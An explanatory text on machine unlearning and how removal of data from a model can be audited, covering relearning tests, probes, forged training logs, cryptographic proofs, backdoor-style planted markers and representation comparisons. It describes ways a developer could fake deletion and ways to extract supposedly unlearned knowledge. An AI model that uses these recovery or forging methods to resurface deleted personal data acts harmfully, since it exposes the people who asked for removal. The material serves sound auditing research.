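### Restoring a single bias

Suppression left A intact because it changed only the decoder. Samanta and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the network with a penalty on B's output, so the representation still contained B by design. In 100 such networks, detection of B was 0.505 after suppression. They then restored one number in each network, B's decoder bias, to its earlier value, and detection rose to 0.815.

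This works because the ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Suppose B's score before the bias is 0.6 for an input that contains B and 0.1 for one that doesn't. With a bias of −1, both outputs are zero. With a bias of zero, the outputs are 0.6 and 0.1, so the difference reappears. Changing the bias can't create a difference that isn't already in the scores.

A larger output does not by itself show recovery. When Samanta and colleagues took the absolute value of the suppressed score instead of applying the ReLU, the output for B increased, but detection was 0.159, far worse than chance, because the changed network responded more strongly when B was absent. Relearning tests also need to check whether the answers are correct, since a model can give more answers without recovering the right ones.

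A small output can still reveal whether B is present. With GELU, a smoother function than ReLU, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but detection barely changed, from 0.853 to 0.851. The network still ranked inputs with B above inputs without it.

Restoring the bias worked less well in 30 networks whose encoders had learned their own directions. It raised detection only from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 before suppression. It also requires a saved copy of the old bias, so Samanta and colleagues present it as a way to study suppression, not as a general attack.

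### Training the encoder as well

The recovery failed when the encoder trained at the same rate as the decoder during suppression. The length of B's direction in the encoder shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the old bias then gave a detection score of 0.501.

Training on the other features was enough to shrink B's direction. Samanta and colleagues first suppressed the networks' output for B, then unfroze the encoder and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's direction shrank to 0.0025 when B still appeared in the inputs, but stayed at exactly 0.2 when they set B to zero in the inputs.

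B occurs independently of the other features, so its contribution to the shared representation only adds noise to their reconstruction. If everything else stays fixed, the extra loss is proportional to

vᵀHv

where v is B's direction in the encoder and H measures how strongly changes in the representation affect the other outputs. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the parts of v that disturb those outputs and leaves the rest alone. When features are correlated, as they usually are in language, the argument no longer holds, because B can then help to predict the others.

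### Why a failed probe doesn't prove absence

After the encoder had trained, the representation still held faint information about B that a linear probe could not detect. The linear probe scored 0.511 for B, down from 0.867, but a probe made of many small decision trees, which can pick up nonlinear patterns, scored 0.722, down from 0.931. The remaining information was fragile: when Samanta and colleagues added a little random noise to the representation, the tree probe's score fell to 0.502.

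Even a stronger probe could miss stored facts, because it reads the representation of a particular input, while the knowledge is in the weights. Suppose the weights still link Marta Lind to Oslo, but unlearning has disabled the step that looks up the link. The representation after "Marta Lind lives in" may then contain nothing about Oslo, in which case no probe of it could find the city. Fine-tuning that restores the lookup could still bring the answer back. Deeb and Roger give RMU as a real example, since probes of models unlearned with it don't reach high accuracy, but suitable prompts can still extract the knowledge.

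## Whether removal can be proved to an outsider

Suppose the hiring firm tells the applicant that it has removed her application from its model. Whether anyone can confirm this depends on what they can access.

The firm itself has the training data, the code and every saved version of the weights. With a small model, it can retrain many times without the application and compare the results. It can't afford to do this with a large language model, so it has to rely on relearning tests and similar measurements. These can reveal leftover information but can't show that none remains.

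An auditor with a copy of the weights can run many of the same tests, but must rely on the firm to say which examples went into training. The applicant can only send queries, and the firm controls the answers she gets. According to Shankar and colleagues, most published evaluations of unlearned language models assume that an attacker, too, can only send queries.

### Different data, same weights

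*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that removal cannot be proved by showing that training without the application could have produced the model's weights, because training with it could have produced the same weights.

A training step usually depends on the data only through the average gradient of a small batch of examples. In the one-weight model, the gradient for a batch is w minus the batch's mean. If the training data include 2, 5, 7 and 10, the batches {2, 10} and {5, 7} both have a mean of 6, so they change w by the same amount. Someone who sees w before and after the step can't tell whether the step used the 10.

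Real batches seldom match exactly, but large ones come close because averaging smooths out the differences between examples. Let σ² be the total variance of a single example's gradient and b the batch size. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a batch's average gradient is at least ε away from the overall mean is at most

σ²/(bε²)

With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 10,000, this is 1%. Two independent batches are then both within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other, at least 98% of the time.

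A log of the whole training run doesn't prove removal. In a scheme called proof of learning, the developer saves the weights at each step along with the batch that produced them. A verifier reruns the steps and accepts the log if the results agree within a small tolerance, which allows for rounding differences between computers. A dishonest developer could keep the weights and replace every batch that contained the application with a similar one that didn't. The log would then seem to describe a model retrained without the application, although the model hadn't changed. On a small digit classifier, Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches of 1,000 images that reproduced a step to within about 10⁻⁶.

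Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only the procedure. The developer has to use a method that removes the data's influence and provide evidence that it ran that method.

Their argument applies more to proofs that a model did not train on a text than to evidence that it did. If a model recites a long, unusual sentence from the application, it almost certainly trained on that sentence or a copy of it, whatever the log records.

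Substituted batches may also be easier to detect than the original experiments suggested. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much honest reruns differ. At standard numerical precision, the difference was never much above 10⁻⁶, and for the digit classifier on a single type of chip it was about 10⁻⁸. When known forging methods replaced a whole batch, their errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest difference. When they replaced only one example, the errors ranged from close to the honest level to nearly 100,000 times as large, depending on the example and the stage of training. A developer hiding one example has to replace it every time it was used, so a verifier who checks every step will probably notice.

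The verifier still has to choose the tolerance. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who sets it at 10⁻⁸, the level seen on the verifier's own chip. An honest developer who trained on a different chip could be off by 10⁻⁶ and fail the check.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds a theoretical reason to think that substitutes are rare. Under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly drawn example is extremely unlikely to be able to stand in for another, unless someone has engineered the data for this purpose. Exact duplicates are an exception. If two people submitted the same text, swapping one copy for the other causes no error.

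### Proofs of computation

Cryptography can replace the log with a proof that the developer ran an agreed program on agreed data. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a protocol of this kind:

1. The developer publishes hashes of the model, the training records and a list of deleted records. A hash is a short fingerprint that commits the developer to the data without revealing them.
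2. The developer proves that the agreed training program produces this model from these records.
3. When someone asks for deletion, the developer moves the record to the deleted list, runs the agreed unlearning program and proves that it did so correctly.
4. The person receives a proof that the record is on the deleted list. Every later proof of training must show that no record on that list has returned to the training data.

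The protocol identifies each record by its content and its owner's identifier. A dishonest developer could therefore add the same application again under an invented name. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open, because two honest people may also submit the same data.

Gradient ascent was one of the unlearning programs tested. For a linear regression with 100 training points, proving the ascent on ten of them took 53 seconds, while proving a full retraining took almost five minutes. But the proof of ascent certifies only that the developer took the agreed steps. It would be equally valid if those steps had ruined the model or merely suppressed an answer. A proof of computation proves removal only if a theorem shows that the program removes the data's influence, as with retraining or with certified removal for linear models.

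Even a proof of retraining leaves some room for cheating if the developer can choose the batches. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a verifiable random number generator choose them. The system keeps the original dataset fixed and gives each record a hidden bit. Setting the bit to zero removes the record from every gradient calculation, and outsiders can't see which records the developer has removed or how many.

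Random batches don't help when another record has almost the same gradient as the deleted one. Wang and colleagues therefore add a proof that flags such records. They don't settle what to do with a flagged record, which may belong to someone who never asked for deletion.

Proofs for large models are still slow to produce. Wang and colleagues needed 0.94 seconds to prove one training step on 50 examples, for a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a network with 10 million weights and batches of 64. A language model with 8 billion weights is 800 times as large. If proving time grew in proportion, proving 100,000 steps could take up to two and a half years, even before allowing for the much larger batches that language models use.

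If the developer is willing to show everything to a trusted auditor, the auditor can replay the training, which is much faster than a cryptographic proof. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) gives a time of 6 seconds per step for training and auditing, and estimates that this is 220 times as efficient as a competing cryptographic proof.

Another way to reduce the computation is to prove a simpler edit. Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, consider a company that distributes a model to phones, where each copy adapts to its owner's private data. To remove something, the company sends a list of weights to set to zero. The phone sets them to zero, adjusts other weights to protect its owner's adaptations, and proves that it followed the rule without revealing its weights. For an image classifier, the proof took about two hours and 400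 megabytes. Maheri and colleagues consider proofs of full retraining or of many passes of gradient ascent too demanding for such devices. The proof does not include a comparison with a retrained model, which they make only in their experiments.

### Planted markers

Someone who can only query a model may be able to check whether her data was deleted if she prepared before training. She adds a distinctive mark, such as a small colored square, to some of her photographs and gives them all the same wrong label. A model trained on them learns to associate the mark with that label. After asking for deletion, she submits new photographs with the mark.

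Suppose there are ten possible labels, and a model that was never trained on the mark would choose hers 10% of the time. If the tested model chooses her label for 25 out of 30 marked photographs, it has clearly not forgotten them. Three out of 30 is what she would expect after a real deletion.

She would expect the same result if the developer had removed only the mark's effect. The mark is a backdoor, or hidden trigger, and *TruVRF* (2024) points out that the check becomes less accurate once the developer uses standard defenses against backdoors. A developer might use these defenses for ordinary security reasons, with no intention to deceive. Until the developer does so, others could exploit the mark. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) also concludes that these checks inherit the drawbacks of backdoors.

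The method also can't help the job applicant, because she didn't mark her application before submitting it. Even if she had, and the mark stopped having an effect, that would not show that the model had lost the information about her lawsuit.

### Comparing representations before and after

A developer can pass checks of a model's outputs without removing anything from the model, as Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) show in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*. They propose that auditors compare the model's internal representations before and after unlearning.

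Their method runs the original and the unlearned model on the forgotten examples and on an equal number of retained ones. For each example, it measures four kinds of change:

- which units are most active
- which direction the representation points in
- which other examples are its nearest neighbors
- how closely examples of the same class surround it

An update can change every representation a little, so the retained examples serve as a control. The method accepts the unlearning if at least two of the four changes are larger for the forgotten examples than for the retained ones, by more than a random split of the examples would usually produce.

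In tests on image classifiers, the verification method accepted 98.9% of genuine unlearning runs when the request was to remove a whole class, and 94.9% when it was to remove a tenth of the training images. It rejected more than 99% of submissions that changed only the model's outputs. It also rejected most models that were trained further on the images they were supposed to forget, which changes their representations without removing anything.

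In these accuracy figures, a run counts as genuine if the developer carried out a recognized unlearning method, including several approximate ones, so they don't measure whether the result matched a retrained model. The verification method also often accepts incomplete work. It accepted 84% of the class removals and 65% of the others when the developer retrained after removing only three quarters of the images in the request.

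The auditor needs the original model, so the developer has to keep a copy that still contains the data until the audit is over. The auditor also needs retained examples and has to trust the software that reads out the representations. Zhou, Zhu and Liu tested only image classifiers and left generative models to later work.

### Auditing gradient ascent and LEACE

No finite set of tests can establish that gradient ascent has reached its target, which is equivalence to retraining. That equivalence compares whole distributions of models, and the auditor usually has only one model. More models would help only a little. Suppose the auditor repeats the unlearning 300 times and asks each model about the lawsuit once, and none of them mentions it. The true rate of mentions could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), and other prompts or further training might bring the answer back.

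For LEACE, the auditor can check the target property directly by computing the covariance of each edited coordinate with the concept label. On the sample used to fit the eraser, the covariances should be zero apart from rounding error.

On new examples, the measured covariances between the coordinates and the label won't be exactly zero. Suppose each coordinate has variance 1 and the label is 1 or −1 equally often. With 10,000 new examples, a measured covariance is typically off by about 0.01, even if the true value is zero. The eraser adds more error because it removes the covariance found in its fitting sample, which differs slightly from the true one. If that sample also had 10,000 examples, a measured covariance is typically about 0.014 in size, and the largest among several thousand coordinates will be a few times that.

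Values this small can add up, so the auditor can't ignore them. If 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates each had a true covariance of 0.01 with the label, a linear regression on all of them would explain 41% of the label's variance. An auditor who looked at one coordinate at a time could not tell these covariances from sampling error. It is safer to also train a linear classifier on part of the new data and test it on the rest.

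The result applies only to data like the sample. An eraser fitted to applications for office jobs may leave gender readable in applications for nursing jobs, where men and women may differ, on average, in other ways. The auditor has to repeat the test when the applicants change or the firm trains the model further.

Passing the test doesn't rule out nonlinear leakage or show that the weights no longer contain information from a particular application. The test also requires access to the representations and labels, which the applicant doesn't have.

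The table compares what an auditor can conclude from each kind of check.

| Check | What the auditor needs | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying a training log | Training data, saved weights, similar hardware | The listed batches could have produced each step, within the tolerance |
| Cryptographic proof | The published hashes and the proof | The developer ran the agreed program on the committed data |
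| Planted markers | Query access, and marks planted before training | The model no longer responds to the marks |
| Comparing representations | Both models, forgotten and retained examples, trusted software | The forgotten examples' representations changed more than the retained ones' |
| Covariance test for LEACE | Edited representations and concept labels | Little or no covariance with the label, on data like the sample |

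### Similar examples left in the data

Even a flawless proof of retraining may not give the person who requested deletion what she wants. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which each example to be removed had several close variants. For images, they made the variants by altering the original picture. They then removed only the originals and tried to reconstruct training images from the model's weights.

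When the dataset contained no variants, the reconstructions no longer resembled the removed image after retraining from scratch. They still resembled it closely when the variants stayed in the data, even though the retraining data did not include the image itself.

A model retrained without an image can't have been influenced by it, so the reconstruction's resemblance to the removed image must come from the variants the model did train on. No one can tell from a reconstruction which of several similar pictures it came from. Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining can fall short of the definition of unlearning, which they take to require removing all of an example's influence, but retraining did meet that requirement here. Even so, someone with the weights could still recover something close to the removed picture.

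They found a similar pattern in language models with up to 3 billion weights, using gradient ascent with a retain loss and several other methods. They had each model unlearn a single question and answer, then asked it 50 paraphrases of the question that had also been in the training data. After unlearning, a 1-billion-weight Llama model's answers still overlapped with the correct ones more than they had before it learned them, except with one method that had damaged its basic ability to answer.

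For images, Xu and colleagues suggest also removing the most similar examples. Those images may belong to people who want them kept, which is the same difficulty as with the records that Wang and colleagues flag.

### What regulators ask for

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed the related legal question of when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Under the opinion, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from the model, or obtain them through queries, must be insignificant, taking into account all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. Authorities assess this case by case. If a developer processed personal data unlawfully to build a model, authorities can order the developer to erase the data or, where proportionate, the model itself.

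The opinion doesn't define when one person's data count as deleted from a model or prescribe an unlearning method. Its test for anonymity concerns what people can recover, so proving that the hiring firm ran gradient ascent would not be enough if queries still produced the applicant's personal details. Retraining without her application might not be enough either, if the model could still reveal the lawsuit from the newspaper archive.
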